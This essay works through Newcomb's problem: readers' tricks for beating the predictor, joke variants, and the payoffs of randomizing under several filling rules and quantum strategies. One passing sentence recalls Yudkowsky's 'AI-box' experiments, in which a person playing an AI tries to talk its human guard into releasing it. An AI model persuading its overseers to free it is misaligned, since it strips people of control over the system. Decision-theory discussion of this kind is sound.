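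With R = 0.99, an evidential decision theorist would have to value this gesture at more than $979,000 to take both boxes. Asimov said he would willingly give up a million, so his choice makes sense given his values. But it doesn't beat the predictor. Two-boxing is no harder to foresee than one-boxing, and Asimov had announced his decision in writing. He admitted that God would almost certainly have foreseen it.

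### The readers who cheated

Five of the 148 readers in Nozick's count recommended cheating. Gardner's column describes several schemes for getting round the choice, apart from those of readers who hoped to change their minds at the last minute.

Robert Pitkin, the editor of *American Legion Magazine*, imagined sending in Dr. Matrix, a fictional numerologist from Gardner's columns, with a device for scanning the boxes. Dr. Matrix would take only the boxes that had money in them. Pitkin cited a saying from bridge, "one peek is worth two finesses" (a finesse is a gamble on which opponent holds a particular card). He called the result a victory for free will, because Dr. Matrix had introduced a choice that the Being had not anticipated and was not allowed to take into account. Nozick asked in reply, "What prevents the Being from taking this into account?"

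The scanner does surprisingly little for Dr. Matrix. If the opaque box is full, he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If it is empty, he takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. An ordinary two-boxer gets exactly the same amounts without a scanner, and only has the extra trouble of opening an empty box. Pitkin's hope of a big win depends entirely on Omega having filled the box for a man who meant to take everything in sight. (A working scanner does create a real difficulty for Omega if the chooser uses it to contradict the prediction.)

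Ralph Goodrich of Colorado would take only the transparent box. This pays $1,000 whatever Omega has done, but gives up any chance of the million. *How Not to Solve Newcomb's Paradox* (2025) sets such cases aside because the prediction is irrelevant to them. If Omega can predict only "one box" or "both boxes", the plan is a better way to make Omega wrong than anything in the table, because Goodrich does neither. The plan fails if Omega can also predict "transparent box only".

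Nathan Whiting of New York would take both boxes and leave the opaque one unopened. He would get $1,000 and a box that may contain a million, and he would never see proof that Omega foresaw his choice. But leaving the box closed doesn't make the prediction wrong, and if it was wrong, he has a million dollars in a box he won't open.

Richard Miles of California suggested that, before choosing, he would offer to sell somebody else the contents of whatever he took for $10,000. If Omega is perfect, the buyer receives $1,000,000 if Miles one-boxes and $1,000 if he two-boxes, so the buyer comes out ahead on average if the chance of one-boxing is more than about 0.9 per cent. Compared with keeping the contents, Miles loses $990,000 if he one-boxes and gains $9,000 if he two-boxes, but he gains only if he finds a buyer who misjudges him. The sale guarantees him $10,000 without making Omega's prediction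 any less accurate.

A commenter on *newcomb variant*, a LessWrong post, later suggested selling both boxes unopened at a fixed price. The buyer would also be paying to learn what Omega did, which the commenter thought should be worth more than any money inside. That gives a well-informed person a reason to buy a box that is probably empty, but it also makes the seller's profit depend on curiosity about Omega, which is unrelated to the problem's payoffs.

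### Jokes about defeating Omega

In September 2022 a LessWrong user called zahmahkibo posted a set of spoof versions of the problem, presented as unpublished drafts. In one, modelled on the film *Ocean's Eleven*, Omega keeps the opaque box in a vault and changes the password every four hours, but doesn't know that its own chief of security has a weakness for redheads. The joke gives Omega, whose only job is to predict what people will do, the kind of blind spot that a heist film needs in a guard.

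Another draft is a badly written email from Crown Prince Agemo, whose name is Omega spelled backwards. He promises to transfer a million dollars to the reader's account and asks for only $1,000 to cover fees. The joke works because one-boxing also means giving up $1,000 while expecting a million. The difference is that Omega is stipulated to be honest.

The same collection has an updated version of Miles's sale. The chooser must auction the rights to the winnings, and the box holds a million only if Omega predicted that the winning bidder would be Paul Milgrom, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on auctions. So the million is there only when the buyer knows far more about auctions than the seller.

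In a longer draft, Omega begs the reader to stop reading. Anyone who continues gets the million and beats Omega, but Omega leaves with its feelings hurt and the reader feels terrible about winning. This is funny because Omega usually has no feelings. *My fundamental question about omega* describes it as a perfect predictor that never lies and "really, honestly doesn't care about you".

An older set of jokes comes from *Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts*, a thread that the user steven0461 started on LessWrong in March 2009. It imitates the internet jokes that credit the actor Chuck Norris with impossible feats. Yudkowsky is a well-known one-boxer, but in a joke by the commenter Liron he takes two boxes, "and both boxes contain money". The opaque box can be full in that case only if Omega has made a mistake. SamE's version puts $1 million in each box, for a total of $2,000,000, which isn't in the table.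 In another version Yudkowsky "three-boxes", although there are only two boxes.

RobinZ contributed "Eliezer Omegas on Newcomb's problem", which turns the predictor's name into a verb and puts Yudkowsky, the chooser, in the predictor's role. He would then have to supply the money himself. Another commenter had Yudkowsky climb into an empty box so that he could get out when somebody opened it. This alludes to the "AI-box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an artificial intelligence trying to talk a human guard into releasing it.

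According to one joke in the thread, Yudkowsky can slay Omega with "two suicide rocks and a sling". The sling recalls David and Goliath. The rocks come from a thought experiment on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about what could make anybody believe a rock carrying a message that tells the passer-by to commit suicide. Killing Omega would not help Yudkowsky get the money, because it changes neither the prediction nor the contents of the box.

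### A test for tricks

Each of these jokes breaks a condition the reader already knows. We can examine serious proposals the same way, by asking which condition each one changes and whether Omega would have foreseen it.

| Trick | Condition that it changes | Payoff if Omega foresees it and leaves the box empty | Best payoff if Omega does not foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's defiance | None | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
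| Pitkin's scanner | The contents are hidden until the choice | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Goodrich's transparent box | There are only two options | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Whiting's unopened box | The chooser collects what is in the boxes taken | $1,000 | $1,000 and an unopened million |
| Miles's sale | The chooser keeps what is in the boxes taken | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The vault robbery | Choosing is the only way to get the opaque box | An empty box | $1,000,000 |

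A trick that leaves the conditions of the problem unchanged is just another way of choosing, so Omega's accuracy already covers it, however bold or ingenious it is. If the trick does change a condition, its success applies to the altered problem and leaves the original question open.

Omega might foresee even a trick that feels unpredictable to the person who thought of it, because Omega examined that person's brain, including whatever would lead them to pack a scanner or plan a robbery. Pitkin needed Omega to know people well enough to fill the boxes correctly but miss the most important fact about his visitor. Surprise alone isn't enough, so a trick has a better chance if its result depends on something that no examination of the chooser could reveal, such as a coin that lands after Omega has left.

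### Do the tricks dodge the question?

One commenter accused *Cheating Omega*, whose narrator plans to choose with a quantum coin, of "fighting the hypothetical", which means disputing a thought experiment's premises to avoid answering it. The commenter argued that Omega's accuracy is part of the problem, so bringing in an unpredictable coin changes the subject. They compared this to answering the prisoner's dilemma by using a spoon to tunnel into the other prisoner's cell. They added that if the coin tells the chooser to take two boxes, both will be empty, and Omega will say that it is "altering the deal".

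The post's writer accepted that the game was different, and said the word "cheating" in the title acknowledged this. The point was to see what happens when choosers can use real randomness. People can obtain random-number hardware, and so could artificial agents that read one another's source code before negotiating. A decision theory that cannot handle such devices would be wrong for the real world. If the rules made the chooser promise not to use a coin, that would be another game, in which one-boxing might be right.

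The commenter replied that there is no obvious limit on which possible futures to count. If every physically possible future counts, the chooser might have a heart attack and take no boxes, making both of Omega's predictions wrong. Nobody thinks this solves Newcomb's problem. A thought experiment leaves out most of what could happen so that people can think about one difficulty at a time.

This is a good answer to anyone who offers a scanner or a robbery as a reason to prefer one box or two. But the test for tricks also applies to Omega's defenders. The same commenter proposed a stronger Omega that alters reality so that nothing can interfere with the experiment, and others have suggested that Omega might strike a troublesome chooser with lightning. These answers replace prediction with control. An Omega that empties the transparent box after seeing the coin also breaks the rule that the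 contents are fixed in advance.

Some tricks also expose gaps in the wording. Nozick's statement in Gardner's column has rules only for people who will take both boxes and people who will take only the opaque one, so it doesn't settle what Omega puts in the opaque box for Goodrich. Arbital's version has Omega fill the box "if and only if" it predicted one-boxing, which leaves it empty for Goodrich and everyone else who doesn't one-box. *Newcomb's Paradox*, a statement of the rules on a university physics site, closes the gap differently. It requires "an irrevocable choice between two actions", so taking only the transparent box isn't allowed. That wording also excludes Whiting if taking "what is in both boxes" means opening them, but it doesn't prevent Miles from selling his winnings afterwards.

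These repairs don't settle the original disagreement, because one-boxers and two-boxers can accept either of them. Other gaps matter more. In *Is Omega Impossible?*, a heavily criticized LessWrong post, the writer defended the discussion partly because it had led commenters to see that how Omega gets its predictions right can affect whether to take one box or two. The functional decision theorist of the previous section would agree, because the calculation depends on whether Omega models the chooser's reasoning or guesses from the chooser's age.

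To stop people from beating the predictor by choosing at random, Nozick has his Being leave the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to decide by a random event. Arbital objects that the payoff then depends on how a person chooses as well as on what they choose, and suggests supposing instead that Omega can predict coin tosses. The effect of tossing a coin therefore depends on which version of the predictor is offering the boxes.

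## Can a coin toss beat Omega?

The plan in *Cheating Omega* relies on a result that Omega cannot find by examining the chooser. The narrator will toss two coins, take both boxes if both land tails, and otherwise take only the opaque box. The tosses are quantum ones from a phone app, because a being that knew enough about the thumb flipping an ordinary coin and the air around it might predict how it would land.

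Even if Omega knows the whole plan, it knows only that the narrator will one-box with a probability of 75 per cent, and it must still either put the million in or leave it out. The narrator argues that it must put the million in, since one-boxing is likelier. Similarly, someone guessing the colours of sweets drawn from an urn with three purple sweets for every yellow one does best to guess purple every time, although a quarter of the guesses will be wrong. If the box is full, three of the four equally likely results of the tosses pay $1,000,000 and the fourth, two tails, pays $1,001,000. The average is $1,000,250, which is $250 more than a one-boxer gets from a perfect Omega.

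### Why the gain stays below $500

Let q be the probability of two-boxing. Every chooser in this game takes the opaque box, and only a two-boxer adds the transparent one. The average payoff of any scheme, with coins or without, is therefore:

(probability that the opaque box is full) × $1,000,000 + q × $1,000

If Omega always predicts the likelier act, the box is certain to be full as long as q, the chance of two-boxing, is below one half. The average payoff is then 1,000,000 + 1,000q dollars. Tossing two coins and two-boxing only if both land heads makes q one quarter and adds $250. More coins could bring q to 0.49 and add $490. The gain can approach $500 but never reach it, because once q passes one half, Omega leaves the box empty and the average drops from almost $1,000,500 to about $500. At exactly one half, neither act is likelier, so the rule doesn't determine what Omega predicts.

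Going right up to that edge is unwise. Replacing the two coins with a nearly even coin adds less than $250, but if the coin is slightly more biased than its owner thinks, the whole million is lost. The change pays only if the chance of that loss is below about 1 in 4,000.

Besides paying more on average than one-boxing, the two coins make Omega wrong a quarter of the time.

### A less reliable Omega

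*Cheating Omega* also considers using the coins against a predictor that makes mistakes. This Omega makes a prediction, then rolls a hundred-sided quantum die and reverses the prediction if the die lands on one particular number. It is right 99 per cent of the time about people who don't randomize. In a more extreme version, Omega reverses 49.9 per cent of its predictions and is right 50.1 per cent of the time.

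The narrator lists every combination of tosses and predictions, but the formula above gives the same results in one step. Omega first predicts one-boxing and keeps that prediction with probability R, so the two coins are worth R × $1,000,000 + $250.

| Omega's accuracy about people who don't randomize | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,250 |
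| 50.1% | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,250 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,250 |

The post's figures for the first two rows are correct, but in the last row, where Omega simply guesses, the narrator values two-boxing at $500,500 instead of $501,000. The error matters because the narrator then points out that a nearly even coin also earns about $500 more than one-boxing, and concludes that with quantum dice Newcomb's problem "is not Newcomblike", however well Omega predicts. Against a guessing Omega, two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000, and no coin that leaves one-boxing likelier can match it. Two-boxing stays ahead of every such coin until R reaches 0.50025. Above that accuracy, a nearly even coin beats both one-boxing and two-boxing, as long as Omega still bets on the likelier act.

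The accuracy figures also no longer apply to the person with the coins. The Omega rated 99 per cent accurate predicts the narrator's choice correctly only 74.5 per cent of the time.

### The coins help only a chooser who obeys them

Suppose that the coins come up heads and tails, so the plan is to take one box. The narrator now has every reason to think that the opaque box is full, and another $1,000 is in plain view. A causal decision theorist would take it. If the contents of the box are fixed, taking both boxes with probability q raises the average payoff by $1,000 × q, so the best value of q is 1 and the coins serve no purpose. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) notes that, in general, CDT never strictly prefers to choose by coin. Its followers will consider a toss only when they are indifferent between the options, and in Newcomb's problem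 they never are.

Omega would foresee this too. A chooser who will toss the coins, look at them and take both boxes anyway has a q of 1, whatever the plan was. Omega leaves the box empty and the chooser gets $1,000, the same as without the coins. The narrator is aware of this danger and claims to have "pre-committed" to obeying the tosses, but the coins don't solve the separate problem of whether people can bind themselves in this way.

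An evidential decision theorist has a reason to obey the coins. How they land is no evidence about what is in the box, since Omega could not see them. But overruling them would be evidence that the theorist is the sort of person who overrules coins, and so evidence that Omega foresaw it and left the box empty.

The chooser doesn't have to follow the coins every time. Suppose someone always takes both boxes when the coins call for it, but also takes both one time in ten when the coins call for one. Their total q is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.325. One-boxing is still likelier, so the box is still full, and this chooser averages $1,000,325, slightly more than the narrator. The box becomes empty only when the lapses exceed one in three. A commenter on the post made a related point that somebody who wavers between an 80 per cent and a 90 per cent probability of one-boxing has a single probability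 that combines the two, which is the figure Omega needs.

### Four ways to fill the box

So far Omega has obligingly bet on the likelier act, but the usual statement of the problem does not require this. To say what a coin is worth, one has to add a filling rule for choosers who randomize. Four rules come up repeatedly:

- Omega follows the likelier act, as in *Cheating Omega*.
- Omega leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes. This is Nozick's rule, from the very first note of the 1969 paper. It applies to people who will consciously randomize, for instance by flipping a coin, or by taking one box if the next object they happen to see is blue and both if it isn't.
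- Omega fills the box with probability 1 − q, the chooser's own probability of one-boxing. Aaronson proposed this in 2005 to stop readers from wriggling out of the problem with a coin.
- Omega foresees the toss itself and fills the box only if the coin will say "one box".

The table gives the average payoff for any q below one half. It also gives the accuracy, meaning how often the box's contents match the choice. The dollar and percentage figures are for two coins.

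| Filling rule | Average payoff | With two coins | Accuracy | With two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier act | 1,000,000 + 1,000q | $1,000,250 | 1 − q | 75% |
| Leave the box empty for randomizers | 1,000q | $250 | q | 25% |
| Fill with probability 1 − q | 1,000,000 − 999,000q | $750,250 | (1 − q)² + q² | 62.5% |
| Foresee the toss | 1,000,000 − 999,000q | $750,250 | 1 | 100% |

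Tossing a coin pays off only under the likelier-act rule. Under Aaronson's rule, the box is full with probability 1 − q, so the average payoff in dollars is (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000q = 1,000,000 − 999,000q. Each percentage point of q costs the chooser $9,990, so the best plan is to one-box for certain (q = 0).

An Omega that foresees the toss gives the chooser the same average payoff as Aaronson's rule. With two coins, the chooser gets $1,000,000 three times in four and $1,000 the rest of the time, and Omega is never wrong. Under Aaronson's rule, Omega is wrong three times in eight, and half of those errors favour the chooser. The chooser gets $1,000,000 with probability 9/16, $1,001,000 with probability 3/16, nothing with probability 3/16 and $1,000 with probability 1/16. Someone who mainly wants to prove Omega wrong might accept that gamble, but it pays $249,750 less on average than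 one-boxing.

A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that a coin would still defeat the predictor, which could not be 100 per cent accurate about the result. Aaronson agreed about the accuracy but denied that it mattered, because the predictor only has to know the probabilities to set the chooser's average payoff, which is highest for someone certain to take one box. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, he gave a student the same answer and concluded that randomness doesn't change the fundamental nature of the paradox. Neal agrees that the dispute remains under this rule, since EDT recommends one-boxing for certain and CDT recommends two-boxing for certain, but notes that Omega's accuracy can fall as low as one half.

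The rule also applies to a predictor that makes mistakes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses such a predictor to test a computer program that can choose any probability of one-boxing. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. At full accuracy the predictor predicts one-boxing as often as the program one-boxes, and at an accuracy of 0.5 it guesses. The program did best by always one-boxing when the accuracy was above 0.55, and by always two-boxing when it was below. At exactly 0.55 every mixture paid the same. A mixture is never strictly better here, because the average payoff is a straight-line function of the probability of one-boxing, and a straight line is highest at one of its ends. With Newcomb's usual prizes, the switch comes at an accuracy of 0.5005.

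### Which rule would Omega use?

If Omega cannot foresee the toss and cares only about being right, *Cheating Omega* has the correct rule. Suppose Omega fills the box with probability f and the player takes both boxes with probability q. The contents then match the choice with probability q + f × (1 − 2q), which is greatest at f = 1 when q is below one half. Aaronson's rule and Nozick's both give up some accuracy to make the coin unprofitable. When one commenter on the post brought up Nozick's note, another replied that Omega's predictions would then not be as good as the problem stipulates. If somebody tosses two coins and takes both boxes with a probability of 25 per cent, an Omega that leaves the box empty will indeed be right only 25 per cent of the time.

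The narrator asks whether Omega should punish coin-tossers like this anyway, and worries about the effect on later choosers, who one-box only because they trust Omega's record. Even an honest Omega's record will suffer if coin-tossing becomes common. Suppose everybody tosses two coins and Omega fills every box. It will be right about all the one-boxers and wrong about all the two-boxers, which makes it right 75 per cent of the time. A newcomer could not easily tell this predictor from one that always predicts one-boxing, and against that predictor even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

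But the punishment for tossing a coin lowers Omega's accuracy only when somebody tosses one. If choosers know the rule in advance, as they do in Nozick's version, nobody who wants money will toss a coin, and Omega hardly ever has to make the bad bet. If Omega kept the rule secret, it would have to make that bet far more often.

One commenter on *Cheating Omega* suggested that Omega fill the box only for people who are certain to one-box. Another objected that nobody is certain to, because anyone might die before choosing, so the proposer lowered the requirement to a probability above 99.95 per cent. A chooser who just meets that standard can still use a chance device, but gains at most 50 cents on average. A third proposal was that Omega remove a share of the million equal to q. This gives the same average as Aaronson's rule without the risk, but the narrator objected that Omega may only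 fill the box or leave it empty. The narrator also considered an Omega that never makes the offer to people it cannot predict. A known coin-tosser would then get nothing, not even the $1,000, and would have a good reason to become more predictable.

### How little suspicion spoils the trick

A chooser doesn't know which rule Omega follows. Let s be the chance that Omega leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes, and suppose that otherwise it predicts the likelier act. The coin's average payoff in dollars is then (1 − s) × 1,000,000 + 1,000q, compared with 1,000,000 for one-boxing. The coin does better only if 1,000q is greater than 1,000,000 × s, so s must be below q/1,000.

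Tossing two coins raises the chooser's average winnings only if the chance that Omega punishes randomizing is below 1 in 4,000. The limit is about 1 in 2,000 for a single, nearly even coin and 1 in 100,000 for a coin that lands on "two boxes" one time in a hundred. A chooser who puts the chance of punishment at 1 per cent should expect to lose $9,750 on average by using the two coins.

The coin's advantage is nearly as easy to lose if the chooser suspects that Omega uses Aaronson's rule or can foresee the toss. In either case, the coin-tosser averages $1,000,000 × q less than under the likelier-act rule. Since the possible gain is $1,000 × q, the toss is worthwhile only if the chance of such an Omega is below 1 in 1,000, whatever the value of q.

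It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident, since Nozick's note included the punishment in the first published version of the problem. Omega's record doesn't justify such confidence either. If nobody has tossed a coin before, the record contains no information about what happens to people who do. If some people have and Omega was right about them all, that counts against the likelier-act rule. If ten earlier choosers had each tossed two coins, an Omega following that rule would get all ten right less than 6 per cent of the time, while an Omega that could foresee the tosses would do so every time. The coin is therefore a poor way to make money in the standard problem, because it risks a million dollars for a few hundred.

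The bet is so poor because of the size of the prizes. Suppose that both boxes offer $1,000, so the opaque box holds $1,000 or nothing. Against a perfect Omega, a one-boxer gets $1,000, and so does a two-boxer, who finds the opaque box empty. Under the likelier-act rule, a chooser with a nearly even coin finds the opaque box full every time and takes the other $1,000 almost half the time, for an average of about $1,500. The coin now beats either certain choice as long as s is below q, so the chooser can think it 40 per cent likely that Omega punishes randomizing and still do better on average by tossing the coin.

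If Omega uses Aaronson's rule or foresees the toss, every value of q gives an average of exactly $1,000 in this version. So a chooser who is sure that Omega doesn't punish randomizing can toss the coin without lowering the average. The mechanism of *Cheating Omega* is therefore sound, but it gains very little with Newcomb's thousand-to-one prizes.

### Should the problem allow randomizing?

Neal regards Nozick's ban on choosing at random as unmotivated. Neal suggests that everyone would think it odd if the predictor withheld the million from anyone who used logarithms in deciding. Ruling out random choice seems just as odd, since it is a common strategy in games, for example.

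The comparison is fair to the chooser, who may resent losing a million dollars over a method of thinking. But using logarithms does not make a chooser harder to predict, whereas using an unpredictable coin prevents Omega from being almost always right, and Nozick thought this accuracy crucial. The ban therefore has a purpose, even if it is clumsy. Aaronson's rule and an Omega that foresees the toss also make the coin unprofitable, and neither requires checking how the chooser reached a decision.

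Neal's more technical point is about how the coin affects the assumption of equal accuracy. Suppose that all choosers randomize, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Omega can tell the two groups apart perfectly, so it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second. Four in five one-boxers come from the first group, so Omega predicts 80 per cent of one-boxers correctly. The same reasoning applies to two-boxers, so an outside observer would record R = 0.8 for both.

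A chooser who knows that her own probability of one-boxing is 0.8 can work out that Omega predicted one-boxing. Omega is therefore certain to be right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes. The usual evidential calculation with R = 0.8 gives $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing, but she would actually get $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,001,000 by two-boxing. Over many choosers, her group averages $1,000,200 and the other group $800.

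A chooser who knows her own odds violates Neal's condition that nothing she knows should change the probability of a correct prediction given either act. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition, that nothing she knows should change the overall probability of a correct prediction. She meets this one, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 is still 0.8. But the weaker condition does not support the standard argument for one-boxing, which needs the probability of a full box to depend on the act.

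Neal mentions that one could also count a prediction of one-boxing as correct whenever the chooser was at least as likely to one-box as not. Omega would then have a perfect record against both groups, even though a fifth of the first group left with $1,001,000.

Neal thinks most discussions can ignore randomizing, because choosers typically have no reason to do it. Either argument favors a definite choice, and somebody who is indifferent can just pick. Neal makes an exception for a predictor that relies on several unreliable simulations of the chooser. Neal is right about a follower of CDT facing the ordinary problem. Whether a one-boxer has a reason to randomize depends on the filling rule. Under the likelier-act rule, randomizing is worth up to $500.

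### What counts as random?

A coin helps only if Omega cannot foresee how it will land. In all the formulas above, q has to be the probability that the best-informed predictor would assign, which may differ greatly from the chooser's own estimate. The narrator of *Cheating Omega* makes this point about computers. A program that produces "random" numbers normally calculates them from a starting value called a seed, so anybody who knows the program and the seed can calculate the same numbers. If the chooser runs such a program on a phone that Omega has examined, Omega can know which choice it will produce, even though the chooser sees a 25 per cent chance of two-boxing. Ordinary dice may be good enough against a weak predictor, but the narrator wants hardware that draws on quantum events against a strong one.

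People can also try to randomize in their heads. Neal gives the example of someone who decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Few people know in advance whether theirs do, so the result feels like a coin toss. But they already had that number when Omega examined them. An Omega that foresees the method and the sum will fill the box for people with even totals and leave it empty for everyone else. Before adding up the digits, the chooser can expect an average of $500,500 from this plan, about half as much as from one-boxing.

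Aaronson describes a chooser who decides by a stray memory. The chooser remembers a patronizing counsellor at summer camp, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Nobody could predict this from the chooser's age and occupation. Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor would therefore have to be able to predict everything else about the chooser too, since any memory might settle the choice.

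Most people are bad at acting randomly, though. In a class at Berkeley, Aaronson wrote a simple program that guessed whether a person would next press "f" or "d" on a keyboard. It was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, mainly because people alternate too often. Aaronson couldn't beat the program even though he knew exactly how it worked. One student, who said he "just used his free will", kept it from doing better than chance.

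That program had a long run of earlier key presses to learn from, but Newcomb's problem offers a single choice. Suppose, though, that someone tries to imitate the two coins mentally, and that Omega has a test that predicts either choice with equal accuracy. If the test is right 70 per cent of the time, a prediction of two-boxing raises the probability of two-boxing from 25 per cent to about 44 per cent. One-boxing is still more likely, so Omega fills the box anyway and the plan works. If the test is right 80 per cent of the time, the same prediction raises the probability to about 57 per cent, and Omega leaves the box empty. This happens to 35 per cent of such choosers, and the average payoff falls to $650,250. The plan begins to fail when the test's accuracy exceeds 75 per cent, which is the accuracy Omega gets by always betting on one box.

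Nozick's rule depends on whether the chooser *consciously* randomizes, not on whether Omega can foresee the result. In the blue-object example, the next thing the chooser sees may already be in the room, and an Omega that had looked around would know its colour. Under the rule, Omega must still leave the box empty. If the object's colour will lead the chooser to take one box, Omega will be withholding the million from someone it knows will take only one box.

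The word "consciously" also means that Omega can treat two people differently even if they have the same probability of two-boxing. Suppose one person intends to think the choice through but is so evenly torn that chance events in the brain create a 30 per cent probability of two-boxing. Another person throws dice to get the same probability. If Omega bases its prediction on the more likely act for everyone who doesn't consciously randomize, the first person averages $1,000,300 and the second $300. Nozick's two examples don't settle whether someone who uses a counting rhyme, or who acts on whichever impulse comes first at the last moment, is consciously randomizing.

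Oesterheld and Conitzer, writing about a seller who profits by predicting a customer, argue that a decision to randomize is no easier to hide than any other decision, even though the seller may be unable to foresee how a coin will land. They imagine a detector for the brain activity of somebody thinking "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Using another coin to decide whether to toss the first one doesn't help, because the chooser must still decide to toss that other coin, and Omega can foresee that decision.

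## Does quantum physics favour the chooser or the predictor?

A strong enough Omega could calculate how an ordinary coin will land. On the usual account of quantum physics, though, nothing that exists before a quantum coin toss determines the result, so Omega has nothing to measure. *Newcomb's Paradox*, an analysis on a website about constructor theory, a branch of theoretical physics, gives the example of an automaton that chooses by measuring a particle's spin. Nobody could predict its choice perfectly without violating the laws of quantum mechanics.

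The narrator of *Cheating Omega* prefers the many-worlds interpretation, on which both results of a quantum toss occur, in separate branches of the universe. The narrator then takes one box in some branches and both in others. Omega can foresee all of these branches but cannot match its prediction to each, because they share one past, in which it can fill the opaque box only once. A commenter objected that Omega knows the future, including coin tosses. The narrator agreed that this would work in a universe with a single future. But no experiment can distinguish the single-future interpretation from many-worlds, so the narrator concluded that no physically possible predictor could foresee the toss.

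The narrator gets an average of $1,000,250 by weighting the one-box payoff by 75 per cent and the two-box payoff by 25 per cent, and the result is the same whether those percentages are chances or the weights of branches. As a commenter remarked, any two-boxer with an empty box could boast that other versions of themselves got the million, but the goal is to get the most money in this world.

One reader of Aaronson's blog claimed in 2005 that quantum randomness would make even an exact copy of Aaronson choose differently. Aaronson replied that a predictor who knew the quantum state of a chooser's brain could still calculate the probability of each choice, and under his filling rule it needs nothing else. (He added that learning the state might break the rule that quantum states cannot be copied.)

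### Meyer's penny game

Quantum physics also allows moves that are impossible with an ordinary coin. *Quantum Strategies* (Meyer, 1999) describes a game between two *Star Trek* characters, Captain Picard and the superhuman Q. A penny lies heads up in a closed box. Q may flip it or leave it, then Picard, then Q again, all without seeing it. Q wins if the penny is heads up when they open the box.

With an ordinary penny, Picard can flip with probability one half and win half the time whatever Q does. So he agrees to play, but he loses ten games in a row.

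Q is treating the penny as a quantum object, whose state is a pair of numbers. Heads is (1, 0) and tails is (0, 1). Other pairs are called superpositions, and squaring the two numbers gives the probabilities of finding heads and tails. A flip swaps the numbers. Q uses a different move, the Hadamard transform, which turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). The game then goes like this:

1. The penny starts as (1, 0).
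2. Q's move makes it (1/√2, 1/√2). Anyone who looked now would find heads half the time.
3. Picard flips the penny or leaves it. A flip swaps two equal numbers, so the state is the same either way.
4. Q repeats the Hadamard move, which gives (1, 0). The penny is certain to be heads up.

*Puzzle* (2014), a blog post on the game, explains the trick geometrically. It represents each state of the penny as a point on a globe, and a flip as a half-turn about an axis. Q first moves the penny's state to a point where that axis meets the surface, so a flip leaves it unchanged.

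Q could not achieve this by randomizing. If Q flipped the penny with probability one half, Picard's flip would also make no difference, but no later move could make heads certain again.

Q must also have the last move. Meyer shows that if the game ended after Picard's turn, Picard could win half the time. Q also needs an opponent limited to ordinary moves. If Picard could reverse the sign of the second number, giving (1/√2, −1/√2), Q's last move would produce (0, 1), which is tails. Meyer proved that when both players can choose any quantum move, no pair of definite plans is stable, because one player could always do better by changing plan. Quantum moves do not win every game even against ordinary moves. *Do quantum strategies always win?* (2014) describes a version with entangled particles, which have a joint state but no separate states, and finds an ordinary random strategy that beats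 the quantum player.

### Giving Omega the quantum moves

In 2002 the physicists Piotrowski and Sładkowski, in *Quantum solution to the Newcomb's paradox*, gave Q's trick to Omega. The chooser's decision takes the place of the penny, with one state for one-boxing and another for two-boxing:

1. Omega reads the chooser's intention and fills the opaque box to match.
2. Just before the chooser's move, an automatic device connected to the boxes applies the Hadamard transform to the decision.
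3. The chooser sticks to the intention or changes it, which amounts to a flip.
4. As the boxes open, the device applies the transform again.

The last step restores the original intention whether or not the chooser flipped it. This works for either intention. If the decision starts as (0, 1), step 2 makes it (1/√2, −1/√2), and a flip only reverses both signs, which no measurement can detect. Somebody who meant to one-box and then reaches for the extra $1,000 still ends up one-boxing, with $1,000,000. Somebody who meant to two-box and thinks better of it ends up two-boxing, with $1,000. (In their discussion, Piotrowski and Sładkowski give this last person $0, which does not fit their equations, but the change of mind earns nothing in either case.)

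Piotrowski and Sładkowski conclude that Omega needs only a way to discern intentions, not foreknowledge, and that choosers keep their free will but cannot profit from changing their minds. *An Introduction to Quantum Game Theory* also says that the predictor needs knowledge of quantum mechanics rather than omniscience, because the Hadamard move leads the chooser to confirm the prediction. *Quantum Games and Programmable Quantum Systems* calls such devices a "quantum Trojan horse" because they jam the chooser's tactics.

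The Trojan horse is the more accurate description. The device acts again after the chooser's move, and this second action makes the prediction come true, whereas in Newcomb's problem Omega has finished before the choice and the choice is final. Without step 4, the decision would be in an equal superposition when the boxes opened, and Omega would be right only half the time. A machine that recorded people's intentions and then disconnected the buttons would get the same results without quantum physics.

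The device also works only against choosers limited to ordinary moves. Suppose a chooser means to one-box, so Omega fills the box, and the chooser then makes the sign change that would have saved Picard. The device's last step turns the decision into two-boxing, and the chooser collects $1,001,000.

Piotrowski and Sładkowski end with a variant, inspired by quantum models of markets, that can favour the chooser too. Omega sets the contents of the box to the Hadamard transform of the chooser's state. One equal superposition of one-boxing and two-boxing then guarantees a full box, and the chooser receives $1,000,500 on average. Reversing a sign in that superposition leaves the odds of each choice unchanged but guarantees an empty box, and the average falls to $500. If the chooser makes a definite choice, Omega fills the box half the time, so two-boxing pays $501,000 on average and one-boxing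 $500,000, the same as against a predictor that guessed at random.

### Changed payoffs and Bell's theorem

In *Quantum Solution to the Extended Newcomb's Paradox*, Chi and Jeong let both the chooser and Omega make quantum moves. They consider the original problem unfair because the chooser has nothing to lose, so they fine a one-boxer who finds the box empty. They also give Omega its own payoffs, which turns the problem into a prisoner's dilemma. An umpire entangles the two players' systems, both players move, and the umpire then reverses the entangling. The stable outcome is two-boxing with an empty box when the players use ordinary moves, but one-boxing with a full box when they use a suitable pair of quantum moves.

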